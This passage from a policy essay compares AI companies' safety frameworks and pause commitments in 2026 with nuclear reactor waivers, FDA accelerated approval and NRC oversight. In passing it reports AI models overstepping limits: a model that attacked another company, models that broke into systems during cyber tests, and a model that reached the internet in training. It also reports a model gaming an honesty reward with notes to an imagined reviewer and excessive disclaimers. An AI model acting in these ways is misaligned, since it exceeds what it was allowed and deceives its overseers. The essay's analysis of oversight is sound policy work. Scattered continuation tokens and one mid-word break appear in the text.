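A published rule clearly called for only one of the eight actions, the limits on GPT-6 Astra. A Critical rating requires safeguards, so OpenAI could not have released Astra without any, but the company chose which ones to use. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

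OpenAI also had some control over the timing. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it paused the Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It gave Astra the rating only on 1 September, two days before the release. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High based on the same degree of doubt.

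Anthropic's pause in releases is a borderline case. Releasing a stronger model behind weak classifiers might have broken the company's promise to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons. But Amodei said only that the classifiers were below "the standard that we believe more capable models require", which is a judgement by the company. He also said no incident had prompted the training delay. The accounts of the other five actions do not mention a published rule that required them.

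This is probably because the companies' thresholds are mostly based on what a model can do, while five of the eight triggers concerned what models had already done, such as attacking another company or going beyond their authorised scope. A framework can set a precise threshold for cyber capability without specifying a response to a model breaking into a real database.

### Actions that left part of the danger in place

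An AI company can also comply with a restriction that does not fix the real problem, as Alaska Airlines did. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. 23 days later, one of its models gained internet access during training because of a configuration error. The August measures may have fixed the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face attack, but they did not prevent this later escape.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Shelving the model had a different limitation, because cancelling a release protects the public from misuse by customers but does little about a model that OpenAI's own staff keep using. The July attack began inside OpenAI, with one model that was not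 yet public. A restriction on internal use, like the one Anthropic placed on its frontier model, addresses this risk more directly.

Anthropic's training delay affects only a future model. Smaller research projects continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and so does the use of existing models. The delay's main benefit is likely to be time for other work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Whether the delay reduces risk depends on what those employees finish by January.

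### Fixed deadlines against judgement

The main argument for a fixed deadline is that, like tripwire conditions in general, it settles a hard question in advance. After a trigger, the people in charge may face a launch date, a rival's new model and impatient customers, and they can easily justify waiting another day to act. The bargaining over the inspection date at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant is an example of this kind of delay.

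Outsiders can also see when a company misses a deadline. Anthropic said it would extend its training delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Outsiders would find it very hard to show that the company had broken this condition, because only Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied. A list of tasks to finish before training starts would be easier to check.

Amodei wants the law to set some fixed time periods and considers voluntary commitments insufficient on their own. He has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Security and alignment work could begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use.

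A wait of this kind sets the earliest time an activity may start, whereas the repair time for an aircraft limits how long it may keep flying with a fault. The wait gives people time to test a model but doesn't ensure that they do. One of Anthropic's break-ins went undetected for about seven months, so even a 90-day wait would not have exposed it unless someone had read the transcripts.

The case for judgement is that nobody can list every trigger in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments that had taught it these habits. Probably nobody would have written a tripwire for notes to an imaginary reviewer. The two companies' published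 rules clearly required very few of the actions in the table.

A fixed response can also do harm. A company runs cyber evaluations to learn what its models can do, so a rule that stopped them for months would leave the company unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. A fixed pause also doesn't reward a company for fixing the problem quickly. Amodei wrote in his November essay that he preferred to block training until the matching safeguards exist, because this gives companies an incentive to build safer technology.

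However, the record of 2026 makes judgement look better than it is, because companies announce decisions to pause but usually not decisions to carry on. OpenAI's failure to escalate the warning sign that one of its teams saw in May was also a judgement, or a failure to make one, and the public learned of it only because a serious attack followed.

Restraint by one company can also be expensive. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 for more safety testing, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars and that a race began anyway. Amodei thought he had probably been right, but called it "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the November 2026 delay was announced, so investors did not obviously punish it. But a one-day rise can have many causes,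 and it is weak evidence of what the lost weeks will cost.

The two approaches suit different stages of the response, so they conflict less than they seem to. The minimum equipment list sets the initial restrictions and the repair deadline, and leaves the diagnosis to mechanics. It also lets an airline be stricter than the master list, but not more lenient. Alaska Airlines could keep its aircraft near maintenance bases without anyone's permission, but it could not have ignored a proviso just because the fault seemed minor.

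An AI company could adopt the same division. If a model reached the internet from a sealed test, for example, the engineer on duty would have to stop that test within minutes and all similar tests within an hour. The company would have to write down its conditions for restarting within three days, and someone with no responsibility for the launch date would confirm that they were met. These times are only illustrative. Finding the cause, choosing the repair and adding further restrictions would remain matters of judgement. Any unauthorised action outside the test would count as the same trigger by default, even if nobody had listed it. A false alarm would waste a few hours of computing, which is far less expensive than grounding an airliner. OpenAI's September pause, which apparently began on the day of the incident, suggests that a company can pause this quickly even when its most capable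 models are involved.

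## Waiving, extending and rewriting a condition

When a condition is triggered, the people bound by it can sometimes get it changed instead of repairing the fault or stopping. This can be the right choice. A reactor operator who needs one more hour to finish a repair may create less risk by finishing it than by shutting down, and a company that wrote a rule in 2023 may since have learned that it was a bad rule. But a condition doesn't bind anyone who can change it at will. US reactor operators need the NRC's approval for a change, while AI companies can mostly approve their own.

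### Amending a reactor's licence

A permanent change requires a licence amendment. The operator applies, and NRC staff check the technical case and write a safety evaluation. On 26 February 2026, for example, the operator of the Perry plant in Ohio applied to move its pressure and temperature limits from the technical specifications to a separate report, and it sent further information on 5 May. NRC approved the request in a letter, *Relocation of Pressure and Temperature Limit Curves*, which came with the safety evaluation. Moving a limit in this way generally lets an operator recalculate it later by an approved method without a new amendment, so a condition can become easier to change even if its numbers stay the same.

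Outsiders can object to an amendment. The NRC publishes a monthly notice of amendments it has issued or proposes to issue. The notice of 14 April (NRC, 2026) allowed comments until 14 May and hearing requests until 15 June.

The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019), an appendix to its enforcement manual, describes two faster routes to an amendment in urgent cases. For an "exigent" amendment, the NRC shortens the public notice. For an "emergency" amendment, it informs the public only afterwards. It can do this only if a delay would force the plant to shut down or reduce power, or keep it from restarting, and if the change involves no significant hazard. An operator who created the urgency by applying late can use neither route.

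### A waiver for hours or days

If the time allowed to repair a generator runs out within hours, even an emergency licence amendment may be too slow. The operator can then ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, a short-term waiver. The licence stays the same and the plant will break its condition, but the NRC agrees not to enforce that condition for a stated period.

The safety argument for such waivers is that the NRC considers full power and cold shutdown the two safest states for a reactor. Moving between them adds risk, so shutting down over a part that will work again in a few hours may do more harm than good. Of course, an operator who simply wants to keep selling electricity would say the same thing. The NRC therefore puts the burden of proof on the operator, who must show:

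- why it could not reasonably have avoided the situation, and why there is no time for an amendment
- which condition it would break, what caused the problem, and whether other equipment could have the same fault
- how it will finish the repair within the time requested
- what it will do in the meantime to reduce the risk
- that the added risk is minimal, with a guide value of 5 in 10 million for the extra probability of core damage
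- that its own safety reviewers have approved the request

The head of an NRC regional office, or a delegate, decides after getting agreement from headquarters. NRC analysts estimate the risk themselves if time allows. If they have not finished when the repair time expires, the operator must obey the original condition.

An operator can't use a waiver to carry out planned maintenance, exceed a safety limit, excuse a past violation, or get around the NRC's refusal of an amendment on technical grounds. An operator may depart from its specifications without permission only in an emergency, when it must act immediately to protect the public.

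NRC staff still expect requests for more than five days to be rare, according to a later edition of the guidance, *Notices of Enforcement Discretion*. The operator must put its request in writing within two working days, and the NRC must reply in writing within two more. The NRC publishes both letters, can end the waiver early, and can still penalise whatever caused the problem.

### Hope Creek's 28 hours

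Hope Creek, a plant in New Jersey, has four emergency diesel generators. On 27 January 2025, staff took generator A out of service for planned maintenance. The licence allowed 14 days for this because the plant had a supplementary power source. At 7:35 a.m. on 31 January, staff also declared generator D inoperable because of a problem with its lubricating oil. With two generators out, they had two hours to restore one. If they couldn't, they had another 12 hours to reach hot shutdown, which made the shutdown deadline 9:35 p.m.

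The NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025) gives the timeline. The plant's owner, PSEG Nuclear, alerted the NRC around noon and began reducing power at 8:15 p.m. On a call at 8:30, it asked for 28 more hours, enough to finish the work on generator A with a small margin. It had calculated that the extra time would add 3 in 10 million to the probability of core damage. It also promised to avoid any work that could affect the two remaining generators and to suspend welding and other work that could start a fire. The NRC agreed at 9:15, 20 minutes before the deadline. Generator A was working again at 9:21, so PSEG never used the waiver.

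PSEG had told the NRC that it could not reasonably have avoided the request, because nobody had anticipated the fault in generator D. Inspectors later found several warnings, which the NRC (2025) lists in its follow-up report:

- **23 January:** in a routine test, the pressure drop across D's oil filter was 13 pounds per square inch, when it was normally about zero. Staff should have reported anything over 10, but marked the test as satisfactory.
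- **26 January:** after an alarm, staff drained half a litre of water from part of the oil system. A supervisor suggested checking the engine oil for water, then decided with the shift manager that this was unnecessary.
- **27 January:** just after midnight, staff took generator A out of service. That morning they drained more water from D. Engineers asked for an oil sample, but nobody took one.
- **31 January:** the laboratory returned the results of a sample from 23 January. The oil contained 36 times as much water as PSEG's limit allowed.

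The inspectors concluded that the water would probably have stopped generator D from working as required. If D was already unfit when staff took A out of service, the plant spent more than four days in a state its licence allowed for only two hours before a shutdown had to begin. The supplementary source and the other two generators reduced the danger. By the time the NRC carefully examined a request for 28 hours of known risk, the plant had already spent about 100 hours at a similar risk that nobody had examined.

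The waiver was also granted before anyone knew why water was getting into the oil. The operator is supposed to show that it understands the cause, although the guidance accepts a likely cause when time is short. PSEG's written answer on this point mostly described the planned work on generator A. PSEG returned generator D to service on 9 February without finding the leak, and water appeared in the oil again ten days later. Staff fixed the leak on 4 March.

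The NRC did cite PSEG for missing the warnings. Its *Final Significance Determination of a White Finding* (2025), issued in September, rated the violation as having low to moderate safety significance and announced an additional inspection. PSEG did not contest the rating. This later check matters because officials on an evening phone call are unlikely to discover that a filter reading was wrong a week earlier.

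### What the public list reveals

The NRC lists these waivers publicly in *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees*. The list contains 16 from 2020 to 2025, compared with 20 in 2003 alone. Some plants are now allowed longer, risk-based repair times, which probably expl

 part of the decline, since an operator with up to 30 days for a repair seldom needs a waiver.

The list marks only two requests since 2000 as denied, one in 2012 and one in 2013. Operators can drop a request after an informal conversation, and the list doesn't include these cases, so the low count doesn't show that the NRC approves nearly every request.

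The list also shows repeated requests. The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas has nine entries since 2007, including one of the refusals. An operator who keeps needing exceptions may have a badly chosen limit or poor maintenance, which another waiver won't fix. The NRC therefore asks about previous instances. In one recent request, an operator asked for 48 hours beyond a 72-hour limit and disclosed a similar problem in 2023, when a safety pump took 187 seconds instead of 90 to reach its required pressure.

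The NRC can be less careful with its own rules. In February 2026, it issued a general waiver for late reports of certain events, including some that could have kept safety equipment from working. The waiver was set to expire on 23 November 2026, but inspectors did not have to document when they used it. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often inspectors excused a late report, although they can count how often a plant got extra time for a generator.

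### Approving a drug before the evidence is complete

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes gives permission before it has the decisive evidence, whereas a reactor operator has to make its case before it gets a waiver. Under accelerated approval, a drugmaker can sell a drug after showing that it affects a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, which researchers expect to predict a benefit. The drugmaker must also run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients actually benefit.

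This can give seriously ill people a useful drug years earlier. But it weakens the drugmaker's incentive to finish the trial, because the drug is already earning money and a bad result could end its sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial if they can get the drug on prescription.

In 2022, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted late trials in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Of 278 accelerated approvals, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials (BioPharma Dive). Many of these approvals were recent, but 35 of the trials had passed their planned completion date. Four companies were more than five years late (Medical Economics, *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag*). From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion on 18 drugs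 whose trials were overdue (Myshko, 2022, *OIG*).

One late trial tested Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Makena's maker completed the trial in 2019, 64 months behind schedule. The trial found no benefit, and the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, after the drug had been on the market for about 12 years.

Congress responded at the end of 2022 with a law that, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, gives the FDA more authority to ensure that a confirmatory trial is under way before it approves the drug and requires companies to submit progress reports every six months. The law also clarified the procedures for withdrawing approval. A later study, described by HCPLive, found that companies had not completed most confirmatory studies by the agreed time and faced few consequences for the delay. Its data mostly predate the new powers, so it can't show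 whether they work.

HHS OIG's January 2025 report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, does not settle this either. It examined how the FDA had granted approvals and identified concerns about 3 of the 24 drugs it reviewed, but it did not repeat the 2022 count of overdue trials.

Hope Creek's reactor waiver would have ended after 28 hours if nobody had acted, whereas a drug approval continues until the FDA withdraws it. When an AI company releases a model and promises to finish its tests or safeguards afterwards, the model likewise stays available by default. The company could avoid some of this problem by setting a date when access ends unless the evidence has arrived. This could hurt users if the tests are late for an innocent reason, but it would give the company a strong incentive to finish them.

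### Anthropic's pause commitment

AI companies have more freedom than reactor operators or drugmakers because they can rewrite their own frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

Semafor describes the earlier policy as a "binary trigger" under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model was safe. This slightly oversimplifies the policy, since version 2.2 let Anthropic try interim safeguards first. If those weren't enough, it had to restrict the model further, possibly by pausing training.

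Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in favour of more flexible responses. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Judging by the numbering, Anthropic then revised the policy four more times in about four and a half months, with version 3.4 taking effect on 8 July.

Anthropic first argues that stopping alone may not make anyone safer. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." If the most careful developer stops, less careful ones may train the most capable models, and the careful developer will find it harder to study those models or influence the rules for them. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

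The strength of this argument depends on the danger. If a rival already sells a model that helps people build biological weapons, holding back a second such model achieves fairly little. If no rival has one, holding it back could prevent an attack, at least for a while. And if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each additional model adds risk, whatever competitors do.

The argument also doesn't fully explain the rewrite, because version 2.2 already dealt with this problem. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic could have used or widened this exception instead of dropping the commitment. Later in 2026 it also delayed training for six weeks on its own initiative, so it evidently came to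 think that stopping alone for that long can sometimes be worthwhile.

Anthropic's second argument is that it made firm promises when it knew much less about AI. A board member wrote that the company should avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In 2023, nobody knew which tests would work or what the safeguards would cost. Some thresholds have since turned out to be very hard to test for, and a rule that requires certainty could force a company to stop a harmless model. This is a good reason to revise a policy, but not necessarily to loosen it. A reactor operator who decides that a limit is too strict must keep obeying it until the NRC agrees, whereas Anthropic did not need approval from a comparable outside body.

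The main objection is that other people relied on the promise. Some employees may have joined Anthropic because of it, and some politicians may have seen less need for regulation. Other developers published similar policies, perhaps partly because they expected Anthropic to keep its own. These people could not undo their decisions as easily as Anthropic could change the text. It is hard to know how many people did so, or how much they relied on the pause in particular.

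Critics can also argue that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing is against the company's interests. If Anthropic drops the rule as soon as it might have to obey it, the rule never gave any assurance. The timing partly supports this criticism. In the month of the rewrite, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed the automated-research threshold, and under version 2.2 such doubt counted as crossing it. In November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared the current version of that threshold met.

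That does not prove that Anthropic changed the policy to escape a pause. The old rule would have required a pause only if the company's safeguards had been inadequate, and the two versions define the threshold differently. Changing the rule openly was better than keeping it and quietly breaking it. But the rewrite makes Anthropic's remaining promises less reassuring, since readers now know that the company may change them when competition gets tougher.

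### Clauses about competitors

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may have changed since.

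Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser than OpenAI's. The company argues that some protections do little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and says its own adoption may depend on what the others do. It does not commit to OpenAI's conditions, such as confirming what a rival has done or staying more protective than that rival. An outsider could therefore tell in principle whether OpenAI had misused its clause, but would have trouble showing that Google DeepMind had misused its own.

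OpenAI's test about overall risk resembles the NRC's requirement that a waiver add only a minimal risk, but the two use different baselines. The NRC compares the plant with the same plant in good working order, while OpenAI compares a world that already contains a rival's dangerous model with one that also contains a dangerous model from OpenAI. The more dangerous the rival's model is, the smaller OpenAI's contribution looks. If several companies reason this way, each can conclude that it adds little risk, even though together they make the world considerably more dangerous.

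The requirement to stay more protective than the rival stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but its safeguards could still fall almost to the rival's level. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves. An expiry date would fix this by making OpenAI check every few months whether its reason for lowering them still held.

### Five questions about a revision

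Readers can judge any change to a condition by asking whether it came before the condition was triggered, who made it, whether they gave reasons, whether outsiders had time to comment, and when the change expires.

| Revision | Before the trigger? | Decided by | Reasons published? | Time for comment? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reactor licence amendment | Usually | NRC | Yes | Yes | None |
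| Hope Creek waiver, 2025 | No, but before the shutdown deadline | NRC | Yes | No | 28 hours |
| Anthropic's longer testing interval, 2024 | No, after missing the old one | Anthropic | Yes | No | None |
| OpenAI's reading of its autonomy clause, February 2026 | No, in the report on the model that set it off | OpenAI | Partly | No | None |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Before it declared the automated-research threshold met, but with doubts growing | Anthropic | Yes | No | None |

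Reactor operators can get a quick change or a permanent one, but rarely a change that is both. The exception is an emergency amendment, which the NRC restricts for that reason. The three changes by AI companies took effect immediately and had no end date, and in each case the company that benefited made the decision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the board to consult a separate trust before approving changes. This gives some protection, but the board and the trust are both part of the company's own governance. California law now also requires large developers to publish and justify material changes.

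A change can score well on these questions and still be unsafe. The NRC, an outside regulator, agreed to delay the inspection at Davis-Besse until a fixed date, but the reactor head had already corroded almost through. The questions are more useful for identifying convenient changes than mistaken ones.

The easiest improvement for AI companies would probably be to allow time for comment before a policy changes. If Anthropic had published version 3.0 as a draft and kept the old policy in force for 60 days, critics could have pointed out that the existing exception already covered reckless competitors. A company that can't wait 60 days presumably expects the old rule to matter within that time, which is useful for outsiders to know.

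For urgent cases, a company could copy the reactor waiver. Suppose a hospital depends on one route to the illustrative Model M, and the classifier on that route fails. The owner would normally have to close the route within 15 minutes. A waiver could keep it open for 24 hours for that hospital's verified staff only, with a person approving each answer before it is sent. Someone with no responsibility for revenue would have to agree to the waiver within the 15 minutes, and the company would publish the decision within five days. If nobody with that authority could be reached in time, the route would close.

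## Inspection, reporting and audit by outsiders

When the NRC granted Hope Creek's waiver, it relied almost entirely on the operator's account. Its inspectors later used their legal right to see the plant's test records and found that staff had marked a test as passed when it should have alerted them to a problem. Outsiders checking an AI company mostly depend on what it chooses to publish, although several new laws and voluntary arrangements give them somewhat more information.

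### Inspectors at the plant

Two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work at each operating nuclear plant in the US, so they can look at equipment and records without arranging a visit. Specialist teams from the NRC's regional offices inspect particular areas, such as engineering. Operators also report performance indicators, such as the number of safety system failures.

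The NRC grades its findings by colour. According to Power Magazine, green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. Any colour except green leads to a supplemental inspection. The finding on the broken valve at Browns Ferry was red, and the one on the missed warnings at Hope Creek was white.

The NRC uses the findings and the indicators together to place each plant in a column of a table, which sets the agency's response, according to its *Action Matrix*. NRC guidance from 2024 names five columns, from "licensee response", where the operator deals with its own minor problems, to "unacceptable performance". The NRC increases its oversight as a plant moves toward "unacceptable performance", and publishes a letter on each plant's performance every six months, according to its *Reactor Oversight Process* (2016).

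The table works as a tripwire condition for the regulator itself, because a white finding requires the regulator to carry out an extra inspection.

### Reports within 60 days

Inspectors see only a sample of what happens at a nuclear plant, so operators must also report on themselves. According to NRC guidance, some events require immediate notice through an emergency notification system, while others require only a written report. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* gives operators 60 days from discovery to report that a plant has run in a state its technical specifications prohibit.

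The operator must state when the event happened, how staff discovered each failure and, if known, what caused it. The operator must also say what other equipment could have done the same job, how long a failed safety system stayed out of service after the discovery, and whether it knows of similar events at the plant. A reader can often work out from the report how long the fault went undetected.

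The 60 days run from discovery, so the rule does not shorten the time a fault goes undetected. If an operator discovers a fault after 96 days, the median in Hunter's list for 2024, and takes the full 60 days to report it, the NRC receives the written report about five months after the fault began.

A reactor operator doesn't have to file this kind of report for a breach of a purely administrative requirement or for a late test that the equipment then passed. The same goes for a prohibited state if the specification changed to allow it before anyone discovered the breach. This last exception is fairly harmless for reactors because an operator can't change a specification without the NRC's approval. AI companies can rewrite their own frameworks, so the same exception in a law for them would let a company avoid reporting a breach by loosening the rule before anyone discovered the breach.

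Operators also don't generally have to report an event that occurred more than three years before its discovery.

### Promises that are not in the licence

Reactor operators also make written promises to the NRC, called commitments, that never become licence terms. For example, one operator that wanted a waiver for a diesel generator promised to keep at least 25,000 gallons of usable fuel in each storage tank while the waiver lasted. Commitments are not legally binding, but the NRC expects operators to honour them in good faith. If an operator breaks one, the NRC can use a Notice of Deviation to ask for an explanation and a plan to correct the problem.

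Since 2003, NRC project managers have had to audit a sample of each plant's commitments every three years. To assess how well this worked, the agency's Office of the Inspector General read 88 audit reports, interviewed 54 NRC employees and watched three audits for its *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011). It found that the NRC did not systematically track commitments, so a project manager could not independently produce a list of what a given operator had promised. Of 20 managers asked how they chose their samples, 40 percent searched only the NRC's document archive and 20 percent used only a list they had made themselves.

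The managers also disagreed about what an audit involved. About half of those interviewed would not physically check that the operator had done what it promised, while all the branch chiefs interviewed thought the managers should. In one audit, the inspector general's staff noticed that a project manager had left out a year of commitments. The manager saw no need to add them, because the operator did its own internal audits.

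This matters more because the NRC had sometimes relied on commitments for safety, even though many of its staff saw them as only a bonus. One operator had promised to run its reactor at a lower power than its licence allowed, and NRC staff said that breaking the promise could have made the plant less safe. An NRC lawyer later confirmed that the lower limit should have been set through a licence amendment. In 2007, an inspection found that another operator had still not fulfilled a safety-significant commitment it made in 1979.

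The inspector general made five recommendations, including clearer audit instructions and better training. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2013) shows that all five were closed by November 2013. By then, the NRC (2013) had revised its instructions so that staff could track any commitment that an audit found to be misapplied.

AI companies' safety frameworks are more like these commitments than like a reactor licence, because the company writes the promises and can change them. The inspector general's findings suggest that anyone checking such promises needs a complete list of them from a source other than the company. They also need to inspect the equipment, since a document can list a promise as fulfilled when it isn't.

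### Known problems that nobody fixed

A regulator can also find a lapse and fail to act on it. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) examined Salem, Millstone and Cooper, three plants with long histories of uncorrected safety problems that their owners had shut down. According to the GAO pages reproduced in EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, the NRC required Salem's owner to address 43 deficiencies before restarting the reactors. All but five had been present while the plant was running, and two had persisted for six or seven years.

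GAO gave two main reasons for the NRC's patience. First, plants have several backup systems, so the NRC was confident that a plant was safe even when some of them didn't work. People at Buncefield had reasoned in much the same way. Second, inspectors gave great weight to operators' promises to fix things. Having an inspector on site was not enough at Millstone. A former senior resident inspector there told GAO that he had watched performance slip for several years as maintenance backlogs grew, and that the NRC should have been more aggressive.

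The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a Watch List meant to give early warning of declining plants, but it had not precisely defined when a plant belonged on it. The Salem plant was listed only after its owner had shut it down, and the Cooper plant was never listed. The consultancy Arthur Andersen identified ten other unlisted plants whose indicators resembled those of listed plants.

The NRC responded by telling inspectors to judge operators on what they had done rather than what they planned to do. According to GAO, the NRC rejected two other proposals, which were to assess the competence of a plant's managers and to tell operators in advance what sanctions they would face if they left problems uncorrected. The colour-coded system introduced in 2000 partly meets the second proposal, because it sets the level of inspection in advance.

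David Lochbaum, a critic of the NRC, argued in 2013 that the agency still tolerated known problems. He pointed to 47 reactors that did not yet comply with fire protection rules, including some that were not due to comply for many years. The NRC's performance ratings did not reflect this, so a plant known to be breaking the rules could still have a clean rating.

### Fewer inspections from 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to reduce baseline inspections, which every plant receives regardless of its record. The new rules, together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, cut baseline hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Both resident inspectors stay at each plant, but NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) specifies that a 175-hour engineering inspection will take place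 every three years instead of every year. The team inspection of how operators identify and correct problems also moves to a three-year cycle, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope.

The NRC argues that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections take many hours but produce few findings. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports a similar reason for eliminating five of the resident inspectors' procedures. The most important parts of those five moved into other procedures. The law firm also notes that since 2025 inspectors have aimed for the minimum number of samples in each procedure, instead of a number between the minimum and the maximum, as before.

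The NRC may be right that these inspections were poor value, but the low number of findings may also reflect weak inspections. The hardest cut to justify is the one to inspections of corrective action programmes, because Hunter linked weak corrective action programmes to serious faults. When only the engineering inspection can reveal a fault, the average wait for that inspection rises from six months to 18.

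The NRC plans to review the combined effect of the changes and can add inspections again if safety declines significantly. But it will have less evidence because it also expects to document fewer findings of very low significance.

### AI law, duty by duty

The laws on frontier AI rely mainly on documents that companies write about themselves. The main differences concern who receives these documents and when.

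| Law | Who sees the evidence | How soon | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public sees frameworks and release reports. A state emergency office receives incident reports. | At release; incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026; no penalty publicly known |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public sees frameworks. The state receives incident reports. | Incidents within 72 hours | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |
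| Illinois, SB 315 | An auditor | Every year from 2028 | Audits have not begun |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Around release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Power to fine since August 2026; no fine publicly known |

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that companies can choose the rules but then have to follow them. The law therefore gives a voluntary promise legal force. The NRC can do this only by writing a commitment into a licence or another binding requirement.

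The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A delayed release can cost far more, so a fine alone would not make a company hold back a model it wanted to release. Damage to its reputation might matter more. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

When a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 also requires it to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and their results. In the case of OpenAI's missing risk tiers, if the company assigned a tier for loss of control, it arguably should have included it in that summary. Otherwise, the dispute is again about whether the framework required a tier.

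SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026).

In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code also requires them to send the office a report on each model. These reports can contain details that the company does not publish, so the office may know things about an American model that the American public doesn't.

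**Reporting incidents.** All the deadlines for reporting AI incidents are much shorter than the 60 days reactor operators have, but the AI laws cover far fewer events. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is mainly one in which a stolen or uncontrolled model causes death or injury, or in which a catastrophic risk causes harm. The term also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. By contrast, a reactor operator may have to report a backup generator that was broken for longer than the licence allowed, even if it was never needed.

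A missing classifier that nobody is known to have exploited fits none of SB 53's categories of reportable incident. The break-ins during Anthropic's cyber evaluations may not fit either, because they happened in tests and injured nobody. The state could therefore receive every required report within 15 days and not learn of lapses that would warn it of a worse one.

**Audits.** SB 53 does not require an outside audit. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, warns that without strong third-party verification, the law may be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the statement that "transparency alone is insufficient" from the expert report on which California based its approach. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Their usefulness will depend on what the auditors do. An auditor who sends test inputs down each route learns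 much more than one who reads a policy stating that classifiers run on all traffic, just as NRC project managers learned more when they inspected the plant as well as the paperwork.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. His office would not say whether it was investigating OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project's accusations seem to be the most serious public test of the law so far, and the group had to make them without access to internal documents.

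### What California has yet to decide

Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by making companies produce evidence that the state can verify, but its effect depends on several choices that have not yet been made.

SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, particularly as the cost of a given capability falls.

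California must also decide how detailed a framework has to be. A framework that is too loose can lead to disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, but very detailed requirements could go out of date within months. The state could avoid much of this problem by letting companies choose the tests and requiring them only to specify each condition's trigger, the action it requires and the person responsible.

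Regulators must also choose how to triage incident reports. If California asked for reports of every small lapse, officials might miss the important ones. The NRC's analysts can set most event reports aside at the start, so an office with enough trained staff can ask for minor reports and still find the serious ones.

Ziosi adds that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Finding independent people for this work may be difficult. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

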